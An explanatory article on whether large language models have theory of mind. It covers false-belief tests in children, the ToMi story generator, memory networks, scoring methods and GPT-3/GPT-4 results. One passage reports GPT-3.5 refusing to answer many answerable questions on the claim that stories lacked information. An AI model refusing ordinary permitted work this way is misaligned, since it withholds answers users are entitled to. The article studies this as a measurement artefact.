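# Whether large language models show theory of mind: the gap between belief questions and fact questions

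## What theory of mind is and how false-belief tests measure it

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute mental states, such as beliefs and desires, to others and to use them to predict behavior. Psychologists have studied it since the late 1970s, first in chimpanzees and soon afterwards in young children. In the 2020s, researchers began testing for it in large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They usually borrow a method from child psychology, in which they present a very short story where a character misses something that happens, then ask what that character thinks.

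Sap, Le Bras and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Theory-of-Mind?*, gave the language model GPT-3 a story in which James and Jackson are in a playroom with some beans in a treasure chest. James leaves, and Jackson then moves the beans to the pantry. James will look for them in the treasure chest because he didn't see the move, but GPT-3 answered that he would look in the pantry. Across many such stories, it correctly answered 90–100% of the questions about facts but only 55–60% of the questions about what characters think, where guessing would get 50%.

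Both questions draw on the same few sentences. Anyone who can say where the beans are has understood the story in the ordinary sense of knowing what moved and where it ended up. The question about James also requires keeping track of what he saw, and so of what he now has wrong. GPT-3's scores suggested that a model could understand a good deal of a story without understanding much about the people in it. Newer models do far better. In the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026), van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues judge the output of the leading models to be on a par with that of humans across several tests. The meaning of such scores depends on how the tests work, and the tests were developed before the models existed.

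### Why the belief has to be false

The term "theory of mind" comes from the psychologists Premack and Woodruff (1978), who asked whether chimpanzees have one. By their definition, an individual has a theory of mind if he attributes mental states to himself and others. They called it a theory because nobody can observe these states directly, and because inferences about them can be used to predict behavior. The states include purpose, knowledge, doubt, guessing and pretending, as well as belief.

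Premack and Woodruff tested Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee. She watched videotapes of a human actor trying to reach bananas that hung overhead or lay outside a cage, and then chose between two photographs, one of which showed a solution, such as the actor stepping onto a box. She chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials. Premack and Woodruff favored the interpretation that Sarah took the actor to want the bananas and to know how to get them. They recognized that she might instead have been completing a sequence she knew from her own life, or picking what she would have done in the actor's place.

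The philosopher Daniel Dennett and other commentators saw a more general difficulty, which Bloom and German (2000), in *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task*, explain with a piece of chocolate. Suppose A knows that the chocolate is in the basket and watches B search for food. A may expect B to try the basket without thinking about B's mind, simply because the chocolate is there. As long as B's beliefs are true, a prediction based on those beliefs matches one based on the facts, so we cannot tell from B's behavior which one A made. If B is mistaken about where the chocolate is, B will go where B thinks it is, while an observer who considers only the facts will expect B to go where it actually is.

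### The Sally–Anne test

The psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner turned this reasoning into a test for children in 1983. In their story, a boy called Maxi has chocolate in one kitchen cupboard, and his mother moves it to another while he is out. The children are then asked where Maxi will look for it. Van Duijn and colleagues report that none of the three- to four-year-olds pointed to the first cupboard, where Maxi last knew the chocolate to be, compared with 57% of the four- to six-year-olds and 86% of the six- to nine-year-olds.

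Two years later Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith simplified the story for use with autistic children, and their version became the standard one. An experimenter acts it out with two dolls. Sally leaves a marble in her basket and goes out. While she is away, Anne moves it to her own box. When Sally returns, the experimenter asks the belief question, "Where will Sally look for the marble?" The right answer is the basket. A child who points to the box has given the marble's true location, which Sally has no way of knowing.

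The experimenter also asks control questions. One, at the start, checks that the child knows which doll is which. Another asks where the marble really is (the reality question), and another where it was in the beginning (the memory question). They are there because the belief question makes demands that have little to do with minds. As Bloom and German point out, the child has to follow two characters, remember both hiding places, and take the question to be about where Sally *will* look, not where she should. A child who has forgotten the basket cannot give it as an answer, however well that child understands Sally. So a wrong answer to the belief question is evidence about theory of mind only if the child got the control questions right. (Bloom and German doubt that even this is enough to isolate theory of mind.)

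The control questions also detect lucky passes. A child who didn't notice Anne move the marble will think it is still in the basket and point there. That is the correct answer to the belief question, but the child has reached it without considering what Sally thinks. The same child will answer the reality question incorrectly, which shows that the pass was lucky.

Studies of children often build this into the scoring. *Shall I Trust You?*, a study of children and robots, used the memory and reality questions to filter the answers about belief. *Early Language Competencies and Advanced Measures of Mental State Understanding* included the other common kind of false-belief test, in which a container holds something unexpected. Children looked into a peanut box and found a ball. A newcomer then arrived, and the researchers asked what the newcomer thought was in the box and whether the newcomer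 had looked inside. Children got credit for the belief answer only if they answered the second question correctly, because a child who thinks the newcomer has looked inside is right to say that the newcomer expects a ball.

Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith tested 61 children in 1985.

| Group | Children | Passed the control questions | Passed the belief question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autistic children | 20 | 20 | 4 (20%) |
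| Children with Down syndrome | 14 | 14 | 12 (86%) |
| Children with neither diagnosis | 27 | 27 | 23 (85%) |

Every child knew where the marble was and where it had been, so forgetting the story cannot explain why sixteen autistic children answered wrongly. These sixteen pointed to where the marble really was. A general delay in development is not a good explanation either, since the autistic children had a higher mental age than the comparison groups, and the children with Down syndrome did as well as those with neither diagnosis. The groups were small, and some autistic children passed here and in later studies, so the result does not apply to every autistic child. But it established a pattern that researchers later looked for in language models, with good answers about the facts of a story alongside poor answers about a character's belief. Fact questions serve roughly the same purpose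 in tests of models as control questions do in tests of children.

Young children's errors on these tests are also systematic. Most three-year-olds consistently name the object's real location, whereas a child who was guessing might pick either place. *Five-Year-Olds' Systematic Errors in Second-Order False Belief Tasks* (Arslan, Taatgen and Verbrugge, 2017) describes this pattern, which psychologists call a reality bias. According to the theory of mind entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (OECS), children worldwide go from consistently wrong to consistently right, typically in the preschool years, though somewhat earlier in some places than in others.

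### True beliefs, and beliefs about beliefs

Somebody can pass a false-belief test without considering what anyone saw. In the story about the beans, the right answer about James is also where the beans were at first, so somebody who always named the first location would pass every test of this form. Researchers therefore add true-belief stories, which are the same except that the character is present for the move.

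| Question | James leaves before the move (false belief) | James sees the move (true belief) |
|---|---|---|
| Where were the beans at first? | treasure chest | treasure chest |
| Where are the beans really? | pantry | pantry |
| Where will James look? | treasure chest | pantry |

A fixed rule about locations can get the bottom row right in only one of the two columns. Children under four fail false-belief tasks but pass matching true-belief tasks. Oktay-Gür and Rakoczy (2017) describe this result as consistent across hundreds of studies. We would expect the same result from a child who simply names the real location.

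A first-order belief is what a character thinks about the world, and a second-order belief is what a character thinks that another character thinks. Arslan and colleagues show how one story can test either. Murat puts his chocolate in a drawer and leaves the room, and his sister Ayla moves it to the toy box. The first-order question is "Where will Murat look?", and the answer is "in the drawer", because he falsely believes the chocolate is still there. In the second-order version, Murat passes the window and sees Ayla move the chocolate, but she does not notice him. He knows it is in the toy box, but Ayla thinks he still believes it is in the drawer. The answer to "Where does Ayla think that Murat will look?" is therefore "in the drawer", and the false belief is Ayla's belief about Murat. Children begin to pass verbal first-order tests at around four, and second-order tests one to three years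 later.

In this version of the story, a wrong answer is hard to interpret. The chocolate is in the toy box, and Murat thinks it is there, so a child who answers "the toy box" may have ignored everyone's beliefs or may have considered only Murat's. Arslan and colleagues used a version with one more move, in which the children's mother finds the chocolate and puts it in the TV stand while both of them are away. The chocolate is now in the TV stand, Murat believes it is in the toy box, and Ayla believes that Murat thinks it is in the drawer. They put the question to 72 five- and six-year-olds, and 17% of the answers were correct. Of the wrong answers, 65% gave Murat's own belief and 29% gave the real location. Most of the wrong answers therefore came from children who considered Murat's belief but not Ayla's belief about it, which a count of right and wrong answers would not have shown.

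Further levels are possible, as in "Harry doubts that Mary knows that John thinks he will win." Premack and Woodruff say people become uncomfortable at about four levels.

### What a language model does with such a question

A language model receives the story and the question as text and continues that text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a fragment of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, P(next token | tokens so far), and the program picks a likely one and appends it to the text. The probabilities come from pretraining, in which the model predicts the next token throughout a body of text that often contains trillions of tokens, and an automatic procedure adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to improve the predictions. Nobody programs in a rule about beliefs. If a pretrained model answers the question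 about James correctly, it does so using regularities in what people have written, though much of that writing is about people and what they think.

A base model, such as the original GPT-3, has had only this training. It treats a question as text to continue, so the most likely continuation may be another question instead of an answer. Researchers can get around this by comparing the probabilities that the model gives to two endings, such as "treasure chest" and "pantry". They can also put worked examples into the prompt, which is the text they give the model. These are similar stories, each with a question and the right answer, placed before the test story. The examples show the model what form an answer should take without changing its parameters. Sap and colleagues used between 2 and 24 examples. For belief questions, they took half from true-belief stories and half from false-belief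 stories, so that the examples would not favor one kind of answer.

An instruction-tuned model has been trained further on requests paired with suitable responses, so researchers can ask it a false-belief question much as they would ask a child. A reasoning model has also learned to write out its working before it answers. Developers train such models on step-by-step solutions and often reward them for answers that a program can check, as in mathematics and coding. Van Duijn and colleagues report that early evidence does not show that this extra working helps with stories about who was in the room when.

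A model's score must be compared with chance level, the score that guessing would earn. With two possible answers, chance is 50%, so a model can get a single story right by luck half the time, and researchers need many stories. With three possible answers, as in the version with the TV stand, chance is about 33%. Scores well below chance are also informative. A three-year-old who always names the real location scores close to 0% on false-belief stories and close to 100% on true-belief stories, and the average of about 50% is what guessing between two answers would earn.

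The classic false-belief stories are widely available online with their answers, and van Duijn and colleagues consider them likely to be in most training data. This gives models an advantage over preschool children, because a model that correctly answers the question about Maxi's chocolate may be repeating something it was trained on.

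## Writing fact questions and belief questions about the same story

A program can write thousands of false-belief stories, each with new names, objects and rooms, and work out the right answers. Researchers started using such programs in 2017 to test neural networks far smaller than today's language models. The story about James and the beans comes from ToMi, a program-written collection from 2019. ToMi followed two earlier tests, and their weaknesses explain most of its features.

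### A false-belief test for neural networks

*How Can Memory-Augmented Neural Networks Pass a False-Belief Task?* (Grant, Nematzadeh and Griffiths, 2017) uses a test modeled on bAbI, a set of short reading exercises from Facebook. In one exercise, Mary gets the milk and travels to the hallway, and the question is where the milk is. A type of program called a memory network could solve most of these exercises, and Grant and colleagues wanted to know whether it could also answer questions about the Sally and Anne story.

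A memory network stores each sentence of a story in a separate slot, as a list of numbers. It turns the question into a list of numbers too, called u, and compares u with the numbers m_i for each stored sentence. The better the match, the more weight sentence i gets:

p_i = exp(u · m_i) / Σ_j exp(u · m_j)

The weights add up to 1. The network combines the sentences in proportion to their weights and produces an answer from the result, which is roughly like looking up the sentences relevant to the question. It learns which sentences are relevant from many example stories with answers. Unlike GPT-3, it is not trained on any other text.

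In the test stories, Sally puts the milk in the pantry. In the false-belief version, she leaves, Anne moves the milk to the fridge, and Sally comes back. In the true-belief version, Sally is there when Anne moves the milk. The question is where Sally searched for the milk.

Grant and colleagues trained the network on several kinds of story to see what would carry over to the test. One kind stated Sally's belief outright, as in "Sally believes the milk is in the pantry," and asked where she searched. After training on these stories, the network passed the false-belief test but failed the true-belief test. It seemed to have learned to find the sentence that mentioned both Sally and a container. In the test stories, that is the sentence in which Sally puts the milk in the pantry, so it gives the right answer only if she didn't see the milk being moved. The network would therefore have passed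 a test made up entirely of false-belief stories.

Training on stories of the same form as the test did not help much. Even with equal numbers of true and false beliefs, median accuracy was about 55% on both. Grant and colleagues then gave the network an additional memory for each character, holding only the sentences about events that character had witnessed. Accuracy rose, and came close to 100% when training included every kind of story. But they also told the network who had witnessed which events, and working that out is a large part of what a false-belief test is meant to measure.

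They asked only one question about each story, with no control questions, so a wrong answer might mean only that the network had failed to track where the milk was.

### Adding questions about the facts

Nematzadeh, Burns and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Theory of Mind in Question Answering*, dealt with this by adding the memory and reality questions from the Sally–Anne test. They also added a second-order question and a third kind of story to go with it. All three kinds start with Anne and Sally in the kitchen and the milk in the fridge. Anne then moves the milk to the pantry. Sally stays throughout in the true-belief story and leaves before the move in the false-belief story. In the second-order story, she leaves before the move but returns after Anne has gone and sees where the milk is now, so Anne doesn't know that Sally has seen it.

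| Question | True belief | False belief | Second-order false belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where was the milk at the beginning? | fridge | fridge | fridge |
| Where is the milk really? | pantry | pantry | pantry |
| Where will Sally look for the milk? | pantry | fridge | pantry |
| Where does Anne think that Sally searches for the milk? | pantry | fridge | fridge |

These answers depend on a convention that is unstated in the stories. Nematzadeh and colleagues treat every container as transparent, so anyone who enters a room knows at once where everything is. A reader who pictures an ordinary fridge and pantry could reasonably say that Sally will look in the fridge when she comes back, as she would in the original Sally–Anne test, but that answer would count as wrong.

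Nematzadeh and colleagues tested four networks. In the easier test, each story stood alone, and the best version of every network scored 100%. In the harder test, the networks read several stories in a row and then answered a question about one of them. No network exceeded the 95% pass mark on every kind of question in this test. The table gives the harder-test scores for three of the networks. EntNet, in the last column, can keep a running record of each person or object instead of storing whole sentences.

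| Question | Story | Plain memory network | Separate memory for each character | EntNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | all three | 93–94% | 91–93% | 74–76% |
| Reality | all three | pass | pass | pass |
| Sally's belief | true belief | 78% | pass | pass |
| Sally's belief | false belief | 17% | 56% | pass |
| Sally's belief | second-order | 56% | 90% | pass |
| Anne's belief about Sally | true belief | 43% | pass | pass |
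| Anne's belief about Sally | false belief | pass | 93% | pass |
| Anne's belief about Sally | second-order | pass | 90% | pass |

The plain memory network did worst where the right answer was the less common one for that question. Sally looks in the pantry in two of the three kinds of story, and the network got 17% right in the kind where she looks in the fridge. Anne expects Sally to look in the fridge in two of the three kinds, and the network got 43% right in the kind where Anne expects her to look in the pantry. The network scored 82% overall. Someone who ignored the story's events and always gave the most common answer to each question would score about the same, 83%, because that answer is right in ten of the twelve combinations in the answer key.

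*Exploiting Attention to Reveal Shortcomings in Memory Models* (Burns, Nematzadeh and colleagues, 2018) examines the weights that a memory network gave to each sentence. For second-order questions, the network gave weight to sentences about people coming and going, such as "Sally exited the kitchen." A network can get every second-order question right by checking whether the word "exited" appears, because the true-belief story is the only one in which nobody leaves and the only one in which the answer is the pantry. No single word settles the question about where Sally will look, because she leaves in both of the other stories and the answers differ. Nematzadeh and colleagues changed the answer key so that these two stories had the same answer, which made the key wrong. The network's median accuracy on the wrong key was close to 100%.

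EntNet passed every belief question but got only about three-quarters of the memory questions right. This is odd because both questions have the same answer in the false-belief story, the fridge. A child who failed the memory question would get no credit for the belief answer, but EntNet may deserve some, because its record for Sally could still contain the fridge after its record for the milk had changed to the pantry. We can't tell from the scores alone whether that happened.

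When Nematzadeh and colleagues inserted unrelated sentences into the stories at test time, the networks' overall accuracy on the harder version fell by between 4 and 17 points. In another experiment, they cut the plain network's memory from 50 sentences to 10, which removed most of the earlier stories. Accuracy on the hardest question, about Sally's false belief, rose from 5% to 98%. Much of the networks' apparent difficulty with beliefs came from irrelevant text.

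### How ToMi generates its stories

Each kind of story in the 2018 test had a fixed order of events, so a network could learn to recognize the kind of story and answer without tracking the events. Le, Boureau and Nickel, in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Theory of Mind through Question Answering*, wrote ToMi's generator to make this harder.

The program picks two characters, a room, an object, and two containers in that room. Both characters enter, and the object is in the first container. One character later moves it to the second. The other changes rooms once or twice. The program shuffles these events into a random order, so the character who leaves may miss the move, leave after it, or return in time to see it. Someone who returns may also go to a different room. The program tracks what each character believes and uses this record to classify the finished story as true-belief, false-belief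 or second-order false-belief. It generates stories and discards surplus ones until it has the same number of each type.

Finally, it adds distractors, which may include a third character who enters and leaves and one or two statements about who likes or hates what. In one ToMi story, William and Jackson are in a bedroom with an apple in a red envelope. Jackson leaves, and William moves the apple to a green basket. The story also mentions that Jackson loves the strawberry and that Logan went into the living room and came out again. Neither detail affects the answer to any of ToMi's six questions.

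| Type | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Where was the apple at the beginning? | red envelope |
| Reality | Where is the apple really? | green basket |
| First-order | Where will William look for the apple? | green basket |
| First-order | Where will Jackson look for the apple? | red envelope |
| Second-order | Where does William think that Jackson searches for the apple? | red envelope |
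| Second-order | Where does Jackson think that William searches for the apple? | red envelope |

Ma, Gao and Xu (2023), in *ToMChallenges*, used the same six questions but left out the distractors, because they thought distractors matter more for models trained on such stories than for models given them for the first time. Even with shuffling and distractors, a trained model's success on ToMi did not fully carry over to new arrangements. Sclar, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind*, trained a version of GPT-3 on 6,000 ToMi examples. It scored 98.5% on ToMi, but only 32–68% on three sets of stories that used the same kinds of sentence in new arrangements.

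The memory networks still had trouble with ToMi's belief questions. Arodi and Cheung (2021), in *Textual Time Travel*, tested the same four networks on a corrected copy of the collection, and EntNet did best. It got 100% on memory and reality questions, 87% on first-order belief questions and 84% on second-order ones. Its first-order score combines 92% for true beliefs and 68% for false ones.

That average is less impressive than it looks, because most first-order questions in ToMi concern true beliefs. The program balances the kinds of story, but it generates questions about both characters, and the one who moved the object always knows where it is. In Arodi and Cheung's test set, 1,571 of the 1,995 first-order questions were about true beliefs, so a model that always named the object's final location would have scored 79%.

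### What a belief question requires

To say where the apple really is, a reader needs only the last sentence that gives its location, in which William moves it to the green basket. To say where it was at the beginning, the reader needs only the first such sentence. Neither answer depends on who was in the room.

The reader has to infer where Jackson thinks the apple is, because the story doesn't state it. The answer is one of the same two places, depending on whether Jackson was there when William moved the apple. To work it out, the reader needs to know both locations and keep track of who saw what. For a second-order question, the reader also has to keep track of what each character knows about the other.

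Reasoning about Jackson's belief therefore requires being able to answer the fact questions. But a reader could answer them without tracking who saw what, so correct answers do not show that the reader reasoned about Jackson's belief.

Sclar and colleagues wrote a program that goes through a story sentence by sentence and keeps a separate record of what each character knows and what each thinks the others know. To find out where Bob will look for some celery, the program gives a language model the sentences in Bob's record and asks, "Where is the celery?" This turns the belief question into a fact question about a shorter story. With this help, GPT-3's accuracy across all of ToMi's question types rose by 38 points, to 92%. The program kept track of the characters' beliefs, so the model only had to find a location, which it could already do well.

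### Four ways to answer

A test records only a reader's answers, which the reader can reach in several ways. Suppose a test uses the true-belief and false-belief stories about Sally and the milk in equal numbers, and asks where the milk was at the beginning, where it really is, and where Sally will look for it. Here are four rules a reader might follow.

- **Final location.** Always name the last place the milk went. The answer to every question is "the pantry."
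- **Wording.** Say "the fridge" if the question contains "at the beginning" and "the pantry" if it contains "really" or "will look for."
- **Exits.** Use the wording to answer the fact questions. For "will look for," say "the fridge" if Sally left before the move and "the pantry" if she didn't.
- **Knowledge.** Keep track of where the milk is and of what Sally has seen, and answer the question about Sally from what she has seen.

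| Rule | Memory | Reality | All fact questions | True belief | False belief | All belief questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final location | 0% | 100% | 50% | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Wording | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Exits | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Knowledge | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Without the memory question, someone following the final-location rule would appear to know all the facts. The wording rule gives the right answer to every fact question but scores at chance on belief questions. These scores are fairly close to the ones Sap and colleagues reported for GPT-3, but that does not show that GPT-3 followed a similar rule.

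Sap and colleagues divide ToMi's questions into fact questions and "mind" questions. Rules can produce correct answers to the mind questions without theory of mind, so the paper goes too far if it means that getting these answers right requires theory of mind, whether the belief is true or false. The wording rule gets every true-belief question right without using any information about whether Sally was in the room. The exit rule gets the false-belief questions right as well, and someone could apply it without knowing why leaving the room matters. Sap and colleagues do add that the abilities they tested are necessary but not sufficient for theory of mind, and Nematzadeh and colleagues warn that doing well on toy tasks like theirs is not enough to demonstrate reasoning.

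Arodi and Cheung built a rule much like the exit rule into a network. Their program finds when a character leaves for good and answers questions about that character from the network's memory at that point. If the character never leaves, or comes back, the program uses the memory from the end of the story. For a second-order question, it uses the memory from the earlier of the two characters' departures. Adding this to a network much like EntNet raised accuracy on first-order false-belief questions to 94%, from EntNet's 68%. Arodi and Cheung fairly describe this as building in assumptions about minds, but finding the right moment only requires tracking who is in which room.

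ToMi can expose the simplest form of the exit rule with stories in which somebody leaves and returns before the move. The rule gives the original location, although the character saw the object go to the new one. Adding "unless the character has come back," as Arodi and Cheung's program does, easily fixes this. The repaired rule is much harder to tell apart from real tracking of knowledge, because characters in ToMi can learn where an object is only by being in the room. A story like the one in which Murat watches through a window as his chocolate is moved would separate the two. Under the repaired rule, Murat will look in the drawer, but someone who keeps track of what he knows will answer that he will look in the toy box.

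### Errors and ambiguities in ToMi

ToMi's program for tracking beliefs contained mistakes that affected second-order questions. Arodi and Cheung noticed them while examining their model's answers that had been marked wrong, some of which were right. In one story, Liam leaves the master bedroom, and Hunter then moves a pineapple from a green cupboard to a blue pantry. The question is where Liam thinks Hunter will search for it. Liam missed the move, so the correct answer is the cupboard, but ToMi gave the pantry. The program had failed to update its record of beliefs when a character left before the move and when a character entered a different room.

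Sap and colleagues found the same kind of error when they generated ToMi stories to test GPT-3. For some questions about false beliefs, the answer key gave the object's real location. They removed these 824 questions from their test set of 5,994, which left 5,170. The removed questions were 14% of the set but about 21% of the belief questions, which make up four of every six questions and were the only kind affected. If the removed questions were all second-order, as Arodi and Cheung's account suggests, they were about 41% of the second-order questions.

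With this many errors in the original answer key, somebody who understood every story perfectly would get 100% on the fact questions and about 79% on the belief questions, so a gap would appear where none existed. Every incorrect label gives the final location, so the errors would also raise the score for always naming that location. In Arodi and Cheung's corrected test set, that strategy is right for 63% of belief questions. With incorrect labels at the rate Sap and colleagues found, the figure would be a little over 80%, so ignoring the characters' beliefs would score about as well as understanding them perfectly. A network trained on the original stories would also have learned from incorrect labels, since Sap and colleagues had to remove a similar share of the training questions.

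These errors do not explain GPT-3's low scores on belief questions, because Sap and colleagues removed the affected questions before testing it. For any other result on ToMi, it is worth checking which copy the researchers used. Such mistakes are easy to make. Ma and colleagues print a sample story in which Neila moves a towel from a closet to a cabinet, yet the answer given for where she will look is the closet.

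Other ToMi stories are ambiguous. Sclar and colleagues describe one in which Oliver and Ethan enter the front yard, Liam enters the kitchen, and an object is in a basket. Ethan then goes to the kitchen, and Oliver moves the object to another container. When asked where Ethan thinks the object is, the correct answer according to ToMi is the basket, but the story never says where either container is. To get the intended answer, a reader has to infer that Oliver is still in the front yard, that he could only have moved the object if the basket was there too, and that Ethan must therefore have seen it in the basket.

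Sclar and colleagues gave versions of this story to 20 people. When Oliver moved a hat to a box, 80% of the answers agreed with ToMi. When he moved an apple to a pantry, only 20% did, presumably because pantries are usually near kitchens and Ethan was in the kitchen. This small study covered only one story, so we can't tell from it how many ToMi stories have the problem. This kind of ambiguity lowers scores on belief questions but not on fact questions, because the belief question depends on what Ethan could see from where he was, while the reality question has the same answer wherever the pantry is. Sclar and colleagues fixed the problem in their own copy of ToMi by adding a sentence after each mention of a container to say which room it is in. They also corrected the second-order labels.

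## Scoring the answers and measuring the gap

ToMi's program supplies the right answer to every question. Researchers still have to get an answer from a language model and decide whether it matches, and how they do this can change the score.

### Two ways of taking an answer

One way is to fix the possible answers in advance and compare the probabilities that the model gives them. Sap and colleagues did this with GPT-3. They put worked examples, the story and the question into the prompt, and counted as the model's answer whichever a_i had the highest value of

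P(a_i | worked examples, story, question)

When a question has two possible answers, researchers often report the log odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the two answers' probabilities. The log odds are positive if the first answer is more probable and negative if the second is. For example, if a model gives "treasure chest" a probability of 3% and "pantry" 6%, the log odds of the treasure chest against the pantry are ln(0.03/0.06) = −0.69, so the model's answer is the pantry.

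In this example, the comparison ignores the continuations that make up the other 91% of the probability, so it produces an answer even when the model would have written something else. It also favors shorter answers, because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and each extra token can only lower it. Answers with common words have an advantage too, since those words are more likely than rare ones whatever the story. Researchers can correct for this by dividing each answer's probability by the probability the model gives it without the story. If that were 0.5% for "treasure chest" and 2% for "pantry", the ratios would be 6 and 3, and the model's answer would change to the treasure chest.

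Sap and colleagues tried this correction and found it made very little difference. That makes sense because ToMi's program picks the containers at random, so a word the model favors is as likely to be the first location as the last. The fact questions use the same pairs of containers, and GPT-3 answered those questions well.

The other way is to have the model write an answer and then read it. Reasoning models need this, because probabilities taken straight after the question would leave out their working. But someone has to match the text to the expected answer, and Sclar and colleagues found that some low scores had little to do with beliefs. GPT-3.5, an instruction-tuned successor to GPT-3, scored 1% and 0% on two of their sets of new stories because it refused to answer, on the grounds that the story lacked the necessary information. Flan-T5-XXL, a Google model, tended to name a room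 instead of a container. The smaller Flan-T5-XL, with the researchers' belief-tracking program, got 73% of reality questions right, and 96% once they removed "really" from "Where is the celery really?" Refusals on belief questions make the belief–fact gap look larger, and errors on fact questions caused by "really" make it look smaller.

Researchers can also show the model lettered answers and ask for a letter. In March 2023, Sap and colleagues had to do this with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, because OpenAI's interface no longer let them look up the probability of an answer they had chosen. They compared the two methods using older models and a three-choice test. An early version of GPT-3.5 scored 53% when they compared probabilities but no better than chance (33%) when they asked for a letter. A slightly later version scored 55% with probabilities and 60% with letters. The earlier version evidently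 had some information about the right answers that it could not express as a letter.

More recent work sometimes combines the methods. In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (2026), the researchers told GPT-4o to reply in a fixed format so that the next token would be a container's name, then read off the probabilities of "box" and "basket".

### GPT-3's scores on ToMi

Sap and colleagues tested three sizes of GPT-3, called Ada, Curie and Davinci from smallest to largest. They drew 1,861 questions from their corrected copy of ToMi, 519 about facts and 1,342 about beliefs.

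| Question | Number | Score for always naming the final location |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 278 | 0% |
| Reality | 241 | 100% |
| First-order, true belief | 389 | 100% |
| First-order, false belief | 231 | 0% |
| Second-order, true belief | 389 | 100% |
| Second-order, false belief | 333 | 0% |

Each prompt contained 2, 4, 8, 16 or 24 worked examples of the same type as the test question. The GPT-3 scores of 90–100% on fact questions and 55–60% on belief questions came from Davinci. Using more than four examples did not help much. Davinci usually did better on first-order questions than on second-order ones, as people do.

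Model size affected the belief scores only slightly, and neither of the smaller models got above 55%. It affected the fact scores more. Curie answered fact questions almost perfectly, like Davinci, but Ada struggled with both kinds of question. Ada's gap was therefore smaller than Davinci's even though Ada understood less of the stories, so a small gap is a good sign only if the fact score is high.

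Sap and colleagues also used SocialIQA, a test of everyday social understanding with three answers to choose from for each question. In one item, Aubrey babysits Tracy's kids over the summer to make extra money, and the question is what Tracy will want to do next. Davinci chose "save up for a vacation", which suits Aubrey better than Tracy, over letting Aubrey know they are appreciated. Davinci's best score on the test was 55%, more than 30 points below people's.

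### Correcting for chance and sampling error

The two scores of 55% do not mean the same thing, because guessing would earn 50% on ToMi and 33% on SocialIQA. A standard correction puts them on one scale:

corrected score = (score − chance) / (1 − chance)

Guessing now scores 0 and answering every question correctly scores 1. On ToMi, 55% becomes (0.55 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0.10, and 60% becomes 0.20. On SocialIQA, 55% becomes about 0.33. A ToMi fact score of 95%, in the middle of Davinci's range, becomes 0.90.

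We would expect a corrected score of 0.20 from someone who knew the answer to a fifth of the questions and guessed the rest. The gap between 95% and 60% is 35 points on the raw scale but 0.70 after correction, because half of the raw scale lies below chance.

The scores also depend on which questions the researchers happened to draw. The standard error of a score p on n questions is √(p(1 − p)/n), and the true value usually lies within two standard errors of p.

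| | Score | Questions | Standard error | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 95% | 519 | 1.0 points | 93–97% |
| Beliefs | 60% | 1,342 | 1.3 points | 57–63% |
| Gap | 35 points | | 1.6 points | 32–38 points |

Luck in the choice of questions therefore cannot explain the gap. But the calculation covers only new questions generated by the same program. All of ToMi's stories use the same few kinds of sentence, and a model's score on differently written stories could easily fall outside these ranges.

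### Separating true and false beliefs

As Sap and colleagues added worked examples, Davinci's true-belief score rose up to four examples and then fell, while its false-belief score did roughly the reverse. If Davinci had been getting better at reasoning about beliefs, we would have expected both scores to rise.

The researchers measured how often Davinci named the object's final location. It learned to name that location almost always for reality questions and almost never for memory questions. For belief questions, the rate rose and then fell along with the true-belief score. The researchers concluded that, with a few examples in the prompt, Davinci was probably defaulting to the location mentioned most recently. This recency bias would explain why Davinci answered that James will look for the beans in the pantry. With more than eight examples, Davinci did about equally badly on true-belief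 and false-belief questions.

The examples don't explain the preference for the final location, since half of them had the first location as the answer. Davinci didn't always choose the final location either, or it would have failed the memory questions too. The preference looks more like a fallback for questions Davinci could not answer. ToMi can't show whether this fallback was based on recency, because the location a story mentions last is normally also where the object is. A model biased toward the object's real location, as three-year-olds are, would give the same answers.

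Of the 1,342 belief questions, 778 were about true beliefs, so a model that always named the final location would score 58%. Davinci's best score was only two points higher, within the sampling error. Its corrected score of 0.20 therefore overstates how well it was tracking beliefs, and may reflect only a preference for the final location, which was the correct answer to most of the questions.

A better measure gives true and false beliefs equal weight. If T is the accuracy on true-belief questions and F the accuracy on false-belief questions, applying the chance correction to their plain average gives

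corrected belief score = T + F − 1

With two possible answers, T is how often the model names the final location when the character saw the move, and 1 − F is how often it does so when the character missed it. The score is the first rate minus the second. A model that ignores what the character saw gets 0, whichever location it prefers, and a perfect model gets 1.

### What Sap and colleagues concluded

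Sap and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 lacks this kind of social intelligence without further training or help. They attributed this partly to the kind of text it was trained on, and thought making models larger was unlikely to be the best remedy.

They regard the tested abilities as necessary but not sufficient for theory of mind, so low scores are more informative than high ones. They also point out that any shortcuts in the stories would have made the tests easier, which makes GPT-3's failure stronger evidence that it lacks these abilities. This argument assumes that nothing else about the belief questions made them hard.

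Their conclusion about GPT-3 is well supported, but their doubt that size alone would be enough rests on much less evidence, mainly from three versions of one base model. Later models score higher, but developers changed the training as well as the size, so the improvement does not show whether size alone would have been enough.

### Later models on ToMi

Newer models at first improved on the fact questions but little on the belief questions. When Sap and colleagues tested them in March 2023, with no worked examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo got 60% of the belief questions right and GPT-4 got 59%.

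Sclar and colleagues tested models in 2022 and 2023 on their own copy of ToMi, with 100 questions of each type. The last column shows GPT-4's results with SymbolicToM, their belief-tracking program.

| Question | GPT-3 Davinci | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with SymbolicToM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 98% | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| Reality | 86% | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| First-order, true belief | 75% | 76% | 83% | 98% |
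| First-order, false belief | 25% | 66% | 73% | 94% |
| Second-order, true belief | 14% | 2% | 36% | 98% |
| Second-order, false belief | 26% | 9% | 64% | 89% |
| **Average gap** | 57 points | 52 points | 36 points | 2 points |

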